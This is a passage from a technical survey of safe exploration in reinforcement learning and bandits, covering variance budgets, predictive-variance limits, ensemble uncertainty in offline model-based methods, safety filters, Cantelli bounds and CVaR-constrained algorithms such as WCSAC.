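The agent can thus learn about a set before it is allowed to try the whole set, because a set's variance is the sum of the variances of its parts, which the agent can measure separately. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm instead starts from an arm it knows to be safe and moves gradually away from it, which requires a continuous range of arms. Sets of items don't form a continuous range, because replacing one item can change the total variance sharply.

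### Ten items and a budget of 1

Suppose the agent may pick up to ten items per round from ten available, with a variance budget of 1. Each item has a true variance of 0.05 and a mean reward of 0.3. Together they have a variance of 0.5, well within the budget, and earn 3 per round on average. At first the agent knows only that each variance is at most 0.25, so it has to split the items into groups.

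| Upper bound for each item | Groups | Rounds needed to try all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4, 4 and 2 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 5 and 5 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 6 and 4 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1 |

With the upper bounds at 0.25, the agent earns 3 over three rounds, while the full set would earn 9. The agent needs the two extra rounds for checking.

Hou and colleagues' formula for the margin determines how long the agent keeps playing extra rounds. Suppose that the agent plays a million rounds with δ = 0.05, that the formula's one free parameter is 0.01, and that the measured variances are accurate. The upper bounds then fall to 0.2 after about 8,000 trials of each item and to 0.1 after about 73,000. The agent plays two extra rounds in each of the first 8,000 passes through the items and one in each of the next 65,000, for a total of about 81,000 extra rounds, or 8% of the million.

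### How the price grows

The *regret* of an algorithm is the expected reward it loses compared with playing the best safe set in every round. Hou and colleagues proved that the regret of PASCombUCB is at most of the order of

√(KLT ln T) + (LK²/Δ²) ln(1/δ)

where Δ is the smallest distance between the budget and the variance of any set. The square-root term is the ordinary cost of learning which items are good, and the other term is the price of checking. Halving Δ makes that price four times as high. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% makes it only about 2.5 times as high.

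They also proved that, for some problems, no algorithm that obeys the rule can do much better. The lower bound holds under a condition on K and L. It has the same form without the factors ln T and K², and its term for checking is at most of order T. In practice there may be some room for improvement. PASCombUCB tries each item at most once per pass, so in the split into 4, 4 and 2 it leaves two places in the last group unused.

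For a fixed problem, regret can grow logarithmically with the number of rounds T, much more slowly than √T, even if δ shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of 1/T. Here, too, the upper and lower bounds differ only by factors that depend on K.

If δ shrinks faster than that, regret is no longer logarithmic. With δ = e^(−√T), every algorithm's regret is at least of order √T, and with δ = e^(−T) it is proportional to T. To check a variance with error probability δ, the agent needs a number of trials proportional to ln(1/δ), which is as large as the whole run when δ = e^(−T). At δ = 0 the agent can never finish checking, because no finite amount of data can completely rule out a higher variance. In the example, it would have to stay with four items and earn 1.2 per round instead of 3.

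### Simulated tests

Hou and colleagues compared PASCombUCB with CombUCB1, a standard algorithm without a variance limit, on ten simulated items. Each set could contain up to three items, which gives 175 possible sets, and δ was 0.05. Two items had a variance of 0.24, and the others had 0.04 or 0.01.

- **Budget of 0.751.** No set of three can exceed this budget, so there is nothing to check. The regret of the two algorithms was similar.
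- **Budget of 0.6.** The best set has a variance of 0.52 and is safe, but the agent has to establish that. The regret of PASCombUCB rose quickly and levelled off after about 400,000 rounds.
- **Budget of 0.4.** The best set now exceeds the budget. CombUCB1 kept choosing it and broke the limit in almost every round. PASCombUCB met the safety requirement, but its reward rose slowly for about 1.5 million rounds, until it had confirmed that the best safe set was safe.

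In another test, all ten items had a variance of 0.01, and the budget ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The extra regret from checking grew in proportion to 1/Δ², as the theory predicts. By that rule, it is about 40 times as large at the tightest budget as at the loosest.

The rule works in these tests but takes too long for many uses. An influencer who chooses ads once a day would need about 4,100 years to complete 1.5 million rounds, while an advertising platform that makes millions of choices a day could finish in hours. The tests also don't show how the algorithm performs when items are correlated or when their variances change over time.

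### Trying risky options to measure them

Checking options against the limit is much easier if the agent may try one that turns out to exceed it. An earlier paper, *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2022), studied this version for single arms. The agent has to recommend the arm with the highest mean among those whose variance is below a threshold, and only the recommended arm has to meet the threshold.

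VA-LUCB tries each arm twice and then concentrates on arms that could still be the answer. It drops an arm as too risky when the lower bound on the arm's variance exceeds the threshold. Suppose there are ten arms, δ is 0.05, and an arm with an attractive mean has a variance 0.05 above the threshold. Based on the formula for the bounds, VA-LUCB may then need about 10,000 trials of that arm to rule it out. Those trials would be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable if each one involved a patient. PASCombUCB never has to try a set that it has not shown to be safe.

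Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, build the threshold into the score that the agent tries to minimise. An arm's score is its mean loss if its variance is below the threshold, and the worst possible score otherwise. Their algorithm first tries every arm until it is clear whether the arm's variance is above or below the threshold. It then ignores the arms above the threshold, and its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The guarantee requires that no arm's variance equals the threshold, because an agent could try such an arm forever without classifying it. Hou and colleagues make the same assumption for sets.

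### Putting a price on variance

Mean-variance bandits have no limit at all. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, introduced them with a score to minimise for each arm:

σ² − ρμ

Here μ is the arm's mean reward, σ² is its variance, and the designer chooses the risk tolerance ρ. If ρ is 0, the agent only minimises variance. If ρ is very large, only the mean matters. If one arm has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and another has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09, the first scores better when ρ is 0.1 and the second scores better when ρ is 0.2. Khezeli and Bitar note that algorithms of this kind tend to make rewards less volatile but do not explicitly limit the risk in any round.

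Their algorithm, MV-LCB, picks the arm with the lowest optimistic estimate of the score, so it tends to pick arms whose variance is poorly known. Under Hou and colleagues' rule, by contrast, such an arm uses up more of the budget.

Sani and colleagues also found that switching between arms with different means adds to the variance of all the rewards the agent collects during a run. They call this *exploration risk*, and a limit on each trial's variance does not cover it. Suppose that one arm always pays 0, another always pays 1, and ρ is 0. Neither arm has any variance, so MV-LCB divides its trials equally between them, and the variance of the rewards it collects is 0.25. The regret this causes does not shrink, however long the run. PASCombUCB causes the same kind of variation, even though each trial is within the budget. In the example with ten items, the average reward is 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6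 in the three rounds of an early pass and 3 per round later on.

Later work improved the algorithms for this score. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible mean and variance for each arm at random, given the data so far, and plays the arm that would be best if those values were true. Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, found in simulations that their version beat algorithms like MV-LCB at every risk tolerance. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) proves that a form of Thompson sampling achieves the best possible regret for any continuous risk score, including the Sharpe ratio when rewards are normally distributed. This result does not extend to Hou and colleagues' rule, because a hard variance limit is not continuous. A tiny increase in variance can turn an acceptable arm into a forbidden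 one.

### Strict limits since 2025

More precise estimates of variance would reduce the number of trials needed to check that it stays within the budget. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) derives confidence intervals for the variance of quantities between 0 and 1, the same range that Hou and colleagues assume. Its bounds adapt to how much the data vary, whereas the margin in PASCombUCB depends only on the number of trials and the chosen settings. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, a method that halved it for the same number of trials would need only about a quarter as many to reach a given precision.

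Most of the closest recent work still requires safety in every round but limits a cost instead of a variance. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) requires the agent to stay within a cost limit at all times. Its algorithm skips a round when playing might break the limit, and it spends slightly less than allowed so that it skips fewer rounds. Its regret still grows only logarithmically in T. The skipped rounds play the same role as the extra rounds in PASCombUCB.

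According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025), an agent that must learn unknown constraints can avoid all violations only if it knows a safe action in advance. The regret of the paper's method grows with the ratio of the reward lost by choosing that action to the action's margin inside the limits, so a safe action that earns little and lies close to a limit leads to high regret. Hou and colleagues can do without a known safe action only because the range of the rewards caps each item's variance.

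Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, limit expected loss relative to an existing rule, such as a delivery company's current routes, instead of limiting each trial's variance. Their algorithm mixes the existing rule with a learner and gives the learner more weight when the estimated losses favour it. The expected extra loss compared with the existing rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This guarantee covers the average over the whole run, so a single round can still be very risky.

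Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, come closest to a limit on variance, because in their model the agent's action changes the spread of the cost as well as its mean. The action is a dose, and a larger dose increases a drug's benefit, its toxicity and the randomness of both. They require the actual toxicity, not just its average, to stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose with strength g, where 1 is the full dose, meets the condition if

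g · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where m is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose and κ limits the size of the random part. For example, let τ = 1, m = 0.5, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. A limit on expected toxicity would allow the full dose. If the random part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the actual toxicity would then exceed the threshold in about 16% of patients. The formula allows a strength of at most 0.58, at which about 0.7% exceed it. It is stricter than the required 5% because it has to hold for other distributions as well.

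The agent does not know m, so it uses a pessimistic estimate that improves with data. A dose of zero is always safe, so no one has to supply a safe dose. The designer must, however, know κ or an upper bound on it. Regret grows roughly with √T. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method broke the threshold much less often than algorithms that limit only the expected cost.

Unlike a variance budget, this condition also lowers the dose for a patient whose expected toxicity is high but varies little. But the 5% applies to each patient separately, not to the whole run.

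## Refusing trials whose outcome the model cannot predict

PASCombUCB limits outcome variance. A designer can instead limit predictive variance:

try x only if σ²(x) ≤ v

Here σ²(x) is the predictive variance at input x, and v is the limit. This is the other way to read Kim and colleagues' rule about the "expected variance" of a trial. On this reading, the rule depends only on the model's uncertainty about the result, not on the predicted result itself.

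### A limit on distance from the data

Because a Gaussian process's predictive variance does not depend on the readings, a variance limit amounts to a limit on distance from earlier trials, provided that the designer keeps the model's settings fixed. (If the algorithm keeps refitting the length scale to the readings, they affect the variance indirectly.)

Suppose the agent has made one noise-free trial, and the model uses a squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ and a prior variance of 1. At distance d from that trial, the predictive variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). With v = 0.1, the agent may go as far as d = ℓ√(−ln 0.9), or about 0.32 length scales. The reading makes no difference to that distance. It does matter under the pessimistic threshold rule, which requires the mean minus two standard deviations to be at least 0:

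| Reading at the tried input | Distance allowed by the threshold rule | Distance allowed by the variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 length scales | 0.32 length scales |
| 0.2 | 0.10 length scales | 0.32 length scales |
| −2 | None, and no repeat of the trial | 0.32 length scales |

After a trial does harm, its result is known exactly, so its predictive variance is zero. The variance rule then lets the agent repeat it, just as it would a trial known to be safe.

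An agent can also reach a dangerous input in small steps. Suppose the safety function is 0.9 at the first input, 0.5 at the second, 0.1 at the third and −0.3 at the fourth. If the inputs are close enough together, the earlier trials make each result predictable, and the rule allows all four. The steps can also get longer, so if the second trial is 0.32 length scales from the first, the third may be about 0.59 length scales from the second.

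Noise makes the rule stricter. With a noise variance of 0.25, the predictive variance at the tried input is still 0.2 after one trial, so the designer has to let the agent repeat that input despite the limit. After three trials the variance is 0.08, and the agent may start to move to other inputs. If v applied to the next reading instead of the underlying function, the variance would include the noise and could not fall below 0.25, however much data the agent collected.

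The rule's advantage is that nobody has to supply a safety function. If all the data come from safe operation, such as years of logs from a well-run plant, staying close to the data usually means staying close to behaviour that was safe. This reasoning fails if the logs include accidents.

### Four candidates

Take a threshold of 0, a pessimistic estimate of the mean minus two standard deviations, and a variance limit of 0.05. The model's predictions for four untried inputs are:

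| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Pessimistic estimate | Threshold rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | allows | allows |
| b | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | allows | refuses |
| c | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.7 | refuses | allows |
| d | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.7 | refuses | refuses |

The threshold rule allows a and b, the variance rule allows a and c, and only a passes both.

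If the predictions follow a normal distribution, c has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being safe, yet the variance rule allows it. Lowering v enough to refuse c would also refuse a, which has a larger variance. The variance rule refuses b, although b has only about a 0.13% chance of being unsafe.

The agent still has a reason to refuse b, because whether b counts as safe depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the true standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the pessimistic estimate for b would fall to −1. Doubling the standard deviation of a would lower its estimate only to 0.2, which is still safe.

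### Learning from the trials that the rule forbids

An agent learns most from trials whose results it cannot predict. For a Gaussian process, the expected information from a trial is

½ log₂(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²) bits

where σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. If that is 0.01, a trial of b yields about 3.3 bits and a trial of a about 1.2. A variance limit of 0.05 caps every trial at 1.3 bits, so the agent needs more trials to learn the same amount.

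*Safe active learning* aims to build an accurate model of a whole system from few measurements. In contrast to a variance limit, it chooses the most uncertain input among those it judges safe, so it would pick b from the four candidates. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents such a method for machines like combustion engines and gas turbines, where some measurements are dangerous. One Gaussian process classifies inputs as safe or unsafe. The algorithm picks the safe input with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises with the variance when predictions are normally distributed. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure and tests the method on balancing a pendulum.

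According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), most safe exploration methods, like SafeOpt, choose the most uncertain inputs from some part of the safe set.

For systems that move, the agent also has to consider what happens after it chooses an input. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) describes an agent that visits highly uncertain states, but only if it can plan a safe way back. If it plans one step ahead, it explores slowly because it can only move one step outside the safe set. Planning many steps ahead doesn't help at first, because its uncertainty about the final state is too large for it to explore effectively. Predictive variance therefore limits this agent's exploration even without a rule that caps variance.

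Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, extend the approach to systems that change continuously over time. Here a trial means starting the system in a chosen state and measuring what follows. To choose the starting state, the algorithm:

1. draws many plausible versions of the system from a Gaussian process;
2. calculates the path that each version would take from each possible starting state;
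3. estimates the probability of safety from the share of paths that stay within the limits at every checked time;
4. picks the starting state with the most uncertain paths among those whose probability of safety is high enough.

In a simulated oscillator, both variables had to stay between −4 and 4. The algorithm started from one measured path and had a good model after measuring two or three more. Choosing trials at random took much longer. Results were similar for a predator-prey model. Both systems have only two variables, and random choice is a weak baseline.

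### Stopping where models disagree

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so researchers who work with complex robots usually use an *ensemble* instead. They train several neural networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights. The networks' predictions should differ more where data are scarcer, so the spread of the predictions serves as the predictive variance.

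An agent that learns inside a model needs some limit of this kind. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent searches for actions with a high predicted return, so it finds the places where the model overestimates the return. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a robot can run through a wall, the agent will learn to run through walls.

Two algorithms from 2020 established the main designs, both for *offline* learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded data and can't run trials. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, train four networks and measure the largest difference between any two of their predictions for a given state and action. If it exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends in a "halt" state with a large negative reward. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the uncertainty,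 as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A high enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, an action with a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2 still beats an action with a reward of 0.5 and no uncertainty. Under MOReL's rule, the agent would avoid the first action if 2 were over the threshold.

Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's return in the halting model cannot exceed its real return by more than an error term, but that term can be large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 wherever the agent may go. The error term is then 198, while returns can only range from −100 to 100. The proof also assumes that the model is accurate in the permitted region, and agreement among four networks doesn't guarantee that.

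The halting rule helped. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and data set, and the next best algorithm in 5. Without the rule, the agent's performance often collapsed after a few hundred updates. On a second benchmark, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, MOReL averaged 64.42 and MOPO, which uses a penalty instead of halting, averaged 36.58. It is still unclear whether halting is better than a penalty, since MOPO scored higher on all four data sets for one of the three robots.

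These scores measure reward, not harm. The halting also happens only inside the learned model, so once the agent has its final policy, nothing stops the real robot from entering a state where the networks disagree.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) state almost the same variance rule as above, using the model only where its predictive uncertainty is below a threshold. They also limit the total information lost over a simulated run, because small errors accumulate. If each step loses 0.02 units of information and the limit is 1, the run ends after 50 steps, even if no single step exceeds the threshold.

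They report that a one-wheeled robot trained with these limits learned to race after only 11 minutes of real movement and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. Another of their systems, Dyna-SAuR, applies the rule to real actions by training a filter that replaces an action if it would eventually lead to a failure or to a region where the model is uncertain. The filter becomes less strict as data accumulate. Dyna-SAuR had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that limit expected cost, though it has no formal guarantee.

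### Treating the unknown as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also combines a check for known dangers with a limit on uncertainty, for robots that learn from camera images. Its filter, UNISafe, counts a state as a failure if the model classifies it as dangerous or if the model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The filter then computes the set of states from which the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure, and overrides any action that would take the robot out of that set.

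A simulated car illustrates the need for the uncertainty limit. The recorded data never showed the car entering a certain danger zone. When the agent simulated driving into it, the model predicted that the car would suddenly be somewhere safe. The predicted state looked familiar, so a check on that state alone would not have flagged it. The limit therefore has to apply to uncertainty about the step from one state to the next. In a similar test with the same car, the filter recognised 56% of unsafe states when it checked only the predicted states, and 95% when it used an ensemble's predictions for each step.

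Seo and colleagues choose the threshold from data using conformal prediction. With 99 recorded runs that the model did not train on, for example, they would calculate a high uncertainty value for each run and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. At least 95% of new runs of the same kind will then have values below the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will notice an unfamiliar situation. When they raised the threshold by 0.3 in the car test, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

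The table shows results for a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty from lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
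| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty limit cut failures by a third compared with a filter for known failures only, but led to more interventions and more unfinished runs. The filter in the last row mixed the two meanings of variance by including the randomness of the environment in its measure. It had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

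### Exploring at the edge of known data

An agent that always avoids uncertainty collects no new kinds of data, so its permitted region stops growing. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, propose that the agent aim for medium uncertainty, high enough to be informative and low enough that it can still recover.

Simply rewarding the agent for being at the target level of uncertainty doesn't work well, because it goes to one point on the boundary and stays there, which the paper calls "parking". The paper's reward has two parts. One rewards the agent for moving towards the target level, whether its current uncertainty is too low or too high. The other rewards it for moving along the boundary, since this movement doesn't change the uncertainty and the first part gives no reward for it.

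The researchers tested this with a point that moves on a flat map. With the simple reward, the point stayed in one small area of the boundary. With the two-part reward, it circled the uncertain region and then went to its goal shortly before time ran out. Engineers can test such a policy before use, since it doesn't change while it collects data. But the researchers specified the uncertainty by hand, so their test doesn't show what happens when the estimate is wrong. With more than two dimensions, there are many directions along the boundary, so the agent may keep circling on one loop and miss the rest. Also, only a reward keeps the agent at the target level, so a large enough task reward can make the agent cross it.

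By contrast, SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) uses the spread of one ensemble both to add a penalty to the forecast cost and to set the exploration bonus. The agent therefore seeks out uncertainty as long as the pessimistic cost forecast stays within the limit.

### Models that agree and are wrong

All these methods assume that the networks in an ensemble disagree where their predictions are wrong. However, networks that have learned nearly the same thing give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out about models for engineering design.

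Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the size of this problem in a published model of a four-legged robot that uses an ensemble of five and a penalty like MOPO's. The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well. Over 100 predicted steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But the disagreement was far too small. If the spread were correct and the errors normally distributed, 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% were.

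| Steps predicted | Factor by which the spread was too small |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

An agent can use such an ensemble to avoid the most uncertain tenth of its options, because this requires only ranking them by uncertainty. A fixed limit such as v = 0.05 also requires the uncertainty estimates to have the right scale. If the standard deviation is 6.6 times too small, an input that just meets this limit has a true variance of about 2.2. The threshold rule depends on scale too. If the standard deviations of the four candidates were too small by the same factor, none of them, including a, would pass with the correct values.

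Singh traced part of the problem to the five networks' shared structure, which gave them 89% of their parameters in common. The program also fed the average prediction back to all five at every step, which kept their predictions from drifting apart. When each network continued from its own predictions, 33% of errors were within one standard deviation instead of 4.6%. Networks that Singh trained separately did better than those with a shared structure but still underestimated their errors. A single factor can't correct the spread, because the required factor grows with the number of steps. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not test how much the error harms a policy.

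Disagreement may not even rank predictions by their error when actions are far from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions came from the task policy, but 0.027 when they were random. The signal was therefore close to useless for unfamiliar actions, where a variance limit matters most.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related fault in the type of model used by Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn from images. They trained these models on four simulated tasks and started some predictions from unfamiliar states. The predictions drifted towards situations that were common in the training data. The networks agreed there, so the uncertainty fell even though the predictions no longer matched the real system's behaviour. Where the familiar situations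 had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. In a model that used joint positions and speeds instead of images, uncertainty rose with the errors, as the theory assumes.

The scale of the disagreement can also depend on choices unrelated to the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyses a simplified case in which the variance across an ensemble is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the reported variance, even though the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. A value of v chosen for one ensemble may therefore not suit another.

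### Asking a person

When the rule refuses an action, the agent needs a fallback, such as asking a person. The agent acts alone when the predictive variance is at most v, and otherwise waits for someone to approve the action, forbid it or choose another. The person may know something the data don't show, such as that the floor ahead is wet. Each approved trial also adds data, so the agent should need to ask less often over time.

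The main drawback of asking a person is the attention it requires. UNISafe's filter intervened 38% of the time in the block task. If a person had to decide each of those cases, the robot would need frequent help. Raising v reduces the number of questions but lets the agent take more actions that the model predicts badly.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) combines human intervention with a learned model and a bonus for exploring states on which an ensemble disagrees. The agent gets no bonus near dangerous areas, however uncertain they are, so the bonus doesn't encourage it to go there.

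A variance limit alone is a poor rule for when to ask. Of the four candidates, the agent would ask about b and d but try c, the one the model predicts will do harm. If it also asked whenever the pessimistic estimate was below the threshold, it would ask about b, c and d and try only a. It would still not ask about an input that all the networks wrongly predict to be safe.

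## Trade-offs between the designs and ways to combine them

The five designs differ most in what the designer must know before learning starts and in whether the limit holds while the agent learns.

| Design | What the designer must supply | When the limit holds | Harm it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | A cost signal and a limit | Usually only at the end, and only on average. Barrier methods and SOOPER hold it during learning but need a safe starting policy | Rare runs with very high costs; harm that the cost leaves out | Reward, especially under a tight limit |
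| Threshold on every trial | A safety function, a threshold, a safe seed, and a bound on the function's norm or steepness | At every trial, with a chosen probability, if the bound is right | Harm that the function leaves out; single bad runs when results are random | Any good region beyond an unsafe gap; with too cautious a bound, all exploration |
| Limit on the variance of the return | A limit | Only at the end | Harm that happens in every run; harm that the reward leaves out | Harmless options with a variable return, even if the surprises are good |
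| Variance budget for every trial | A known range for the rewards, and a budget that covers at least one untried option | At every trial, with a chosen probability | Harm that happens every time; joint swings of correlated options | Extra trials for checking, 8% of a million rounds in the earlier example |
| Limit on predictive variance | Initial data, and a model whose uncertainty has the right scale | At every trial, if the scale is right | Harm that the model predicts confidently; errors that all its networks share | Good options far from the data; slower learning |

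The costs in the last column come from different problems, so they don't rank the designs.

Keeping an agent safe while it learns usually requires knowledge of the system. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), earlier methods that keep every step safe with high probability rely on equations for how the system moves, a simulator they can query, a learned model, or a bound on how sharply the system's response can change. An agent under a limit on expected cost can do without all of these, because it learns the costs of its actions by taking them. The variance budget also needs little such knowledge, but it covers only bandit problems.

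### Three drawbacks from 2015

García and Fernández named three drawbacks of constrained methods: the threshold is hard to choose, the methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and return and variance are poor measures of most risks.

All five designs still have the problem of choosing a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier finds the right price for a given limit but not the limit itself. Later work has mostly made the number easier to interpret. An engineer can discuss a 5% chance of any unsafe trial with the people who bear the risk, which is harder to do with a variance of 20. Conformal prediction can also set an uncertainty threshold from recorded runs, as in UNISafe. The predictive-variance limit suffers most from this drawback, because the same value of v can be strict for one ensemble and lax for another. García and Fernández describe a softer floor on return for cases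 where the agent does not know its environment exactly:

P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε

This version tolerates some doubt about the expected return, but the designer then has two numbers to choose.

Limits on expected cost and on the variance of the return still allow short-term disasters, because most algorithms that use them run policies above the limit while learning. SafeOpt and its successors address this problem for separate trials, SafeMDP and SOOPER for agents that move between states, and PASCombUCB for variance. Each method depends on the knowledge listed in the table. A limit on predictive variance addresses the problem only for unfamiliar trials.

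The third drawback applies fully to both limits on outcome variance. A separate cost signal like Geibel's fixes it, provided that the cost includes the harm. The predictive-variance limit has a related weakness, because it doesn't measure harm.

### Variance beside a floor on the mean

A variance limit becomes much more useful when the designer also sets a floor on the mean. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers this case. If the mean return is at least m and the variance is at most v, then for any level h below m

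P(R ≤ h) ≤ v / (v + (m − h)²)

Suppose a return of 0 or less counts as a failure and the mean return is at least 10. A variance of at most 25 then limits failures to 20% of runs, and a variance of at most 1 limits them to about 1%.

The inequality follows from Markov's inequality, which Geibel used for energy budgets. Let d = m − h, and let t be any number ≥ 0. In every run with a return R of h or less, (m − R + t)² is at least (d + t)². If the mean is exactly m, the average of (m − R + t)² over all runs is v + t², so runs with a return of h or less make up at most (v + t²)/(d + t)² of the total. Setting t = v/d minimizes this fraction and gives the formula. In the example with a variance of 25, t is 2.5 and the fraction is 31.25/156.25, or 0.2. A mean above m only lowers the bound.

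Neither constraint is enough alone. A robot that gets a return of −5 in every run satisfies any variance limit, but it always fails. A threshold on the mean return can accept a robot that gets 1,000 in 1% of its runs and 0 in the rest, because its mean is 10, even though it fails 99% of the time.

A designer can also choose an acceptable failure rate first and derive the variance limit from it. For at most 5% failures with a mean of 10, the variance can be at most about 5.3. This limit may be far stricter than necessary, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with a given mean and variance. The 20% bound in the example cannot be lowered, since a return of 0 in 20% of runs and 12.5 in the others has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. If returns with the same mean and variance followed a normal distribution, only 2.3% of runs would fail. For the delivery robot's fast road, with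 a mean of 9 and a variance of 99, the bound is 55%, but the robot crashes in only 1% of runs.

The inequality also applies only to the return, so the delivery robot's route through the private garden satisfies any floor up to 7 and any variance limit.

Instead of two separate limits, the designer can set one:

mean − k × standard deviation ≥ h

By the same inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of runs then return h or less. A higher mean can make up for a higher variance. The rule resembles SafeOpt's pessimistic estimate, but it uses outcome variance instead of predictive variance.

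### The average of the worst runs

For costs, the sign changes and the rule becomes

mean + k × standard deviation ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Many recent algorithms limit a closely related quantity, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

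A CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the mean at the same threshold. If the worst 10% of runs have an average cost of at most 25, the mean over all runs is also at most 25, and no more than 10% of runs can exceed 25. A limit of 25 on the mean alone allows the worst 10% to average 250.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compares a CVaR limit with a limit on the mean cost when the learned cost distribution contains errors. If the limit is β, CVaR averages over the worst share ε of outcomes, and the typical error in the learned distribution is δ, then a CVaR limit guarantees a true CVaR of at most β + δ/√ε. A limit on the mean guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most (β + δ)/ε. For β = 25, ε = 0.1 and δ = 2, these bounds are about 31 and 270.

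CVaR is easy to calculate if costs follow a normal distribution, because it then equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Without that assumption, a larger multiple still gives an upper bound:

| Runs covered | Multiple for a normal distribution | Multiple that is enough for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 1.75 | 3 |
| Worst 5% | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| Worst 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 |

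Tetteh and Fleming's example policy has a standard deviation of 30. The normal formula gives a CVaR of about 63, while the formula that uses a multiple of 3 standard deviations gives the true value of 100. With a limit of 70, an algorithm that assumes a normal distribution would accept this policy.

### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, builds a CVaR limit into soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and favours policies with some randomness. It works as follows:

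1. A critic learns the distribution of the future cost for each state and action, which it treats as normal.
2. The algorithm calculates the CVaR from that distribution.
3. The actor maximises the expected return minus a Lagrange multiplier times the CVaR.
4. The multiplier reacts to the critic's estimate of the CVaR, not to the measured mean cost.

A 2023 version learns the quantiles of the cost and drops the normal assumption.

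Results for WCSAC differ between papers. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that WCSAC and another CVaR method violated their constraints less often than methods that limit expected cost. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), the original WCSAC struggled, while a CVaR version of PPO earned more than PPO-Lagrangian at a lower cost. That comparison used the worst half of runs, whose average cost under a normal distribution is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

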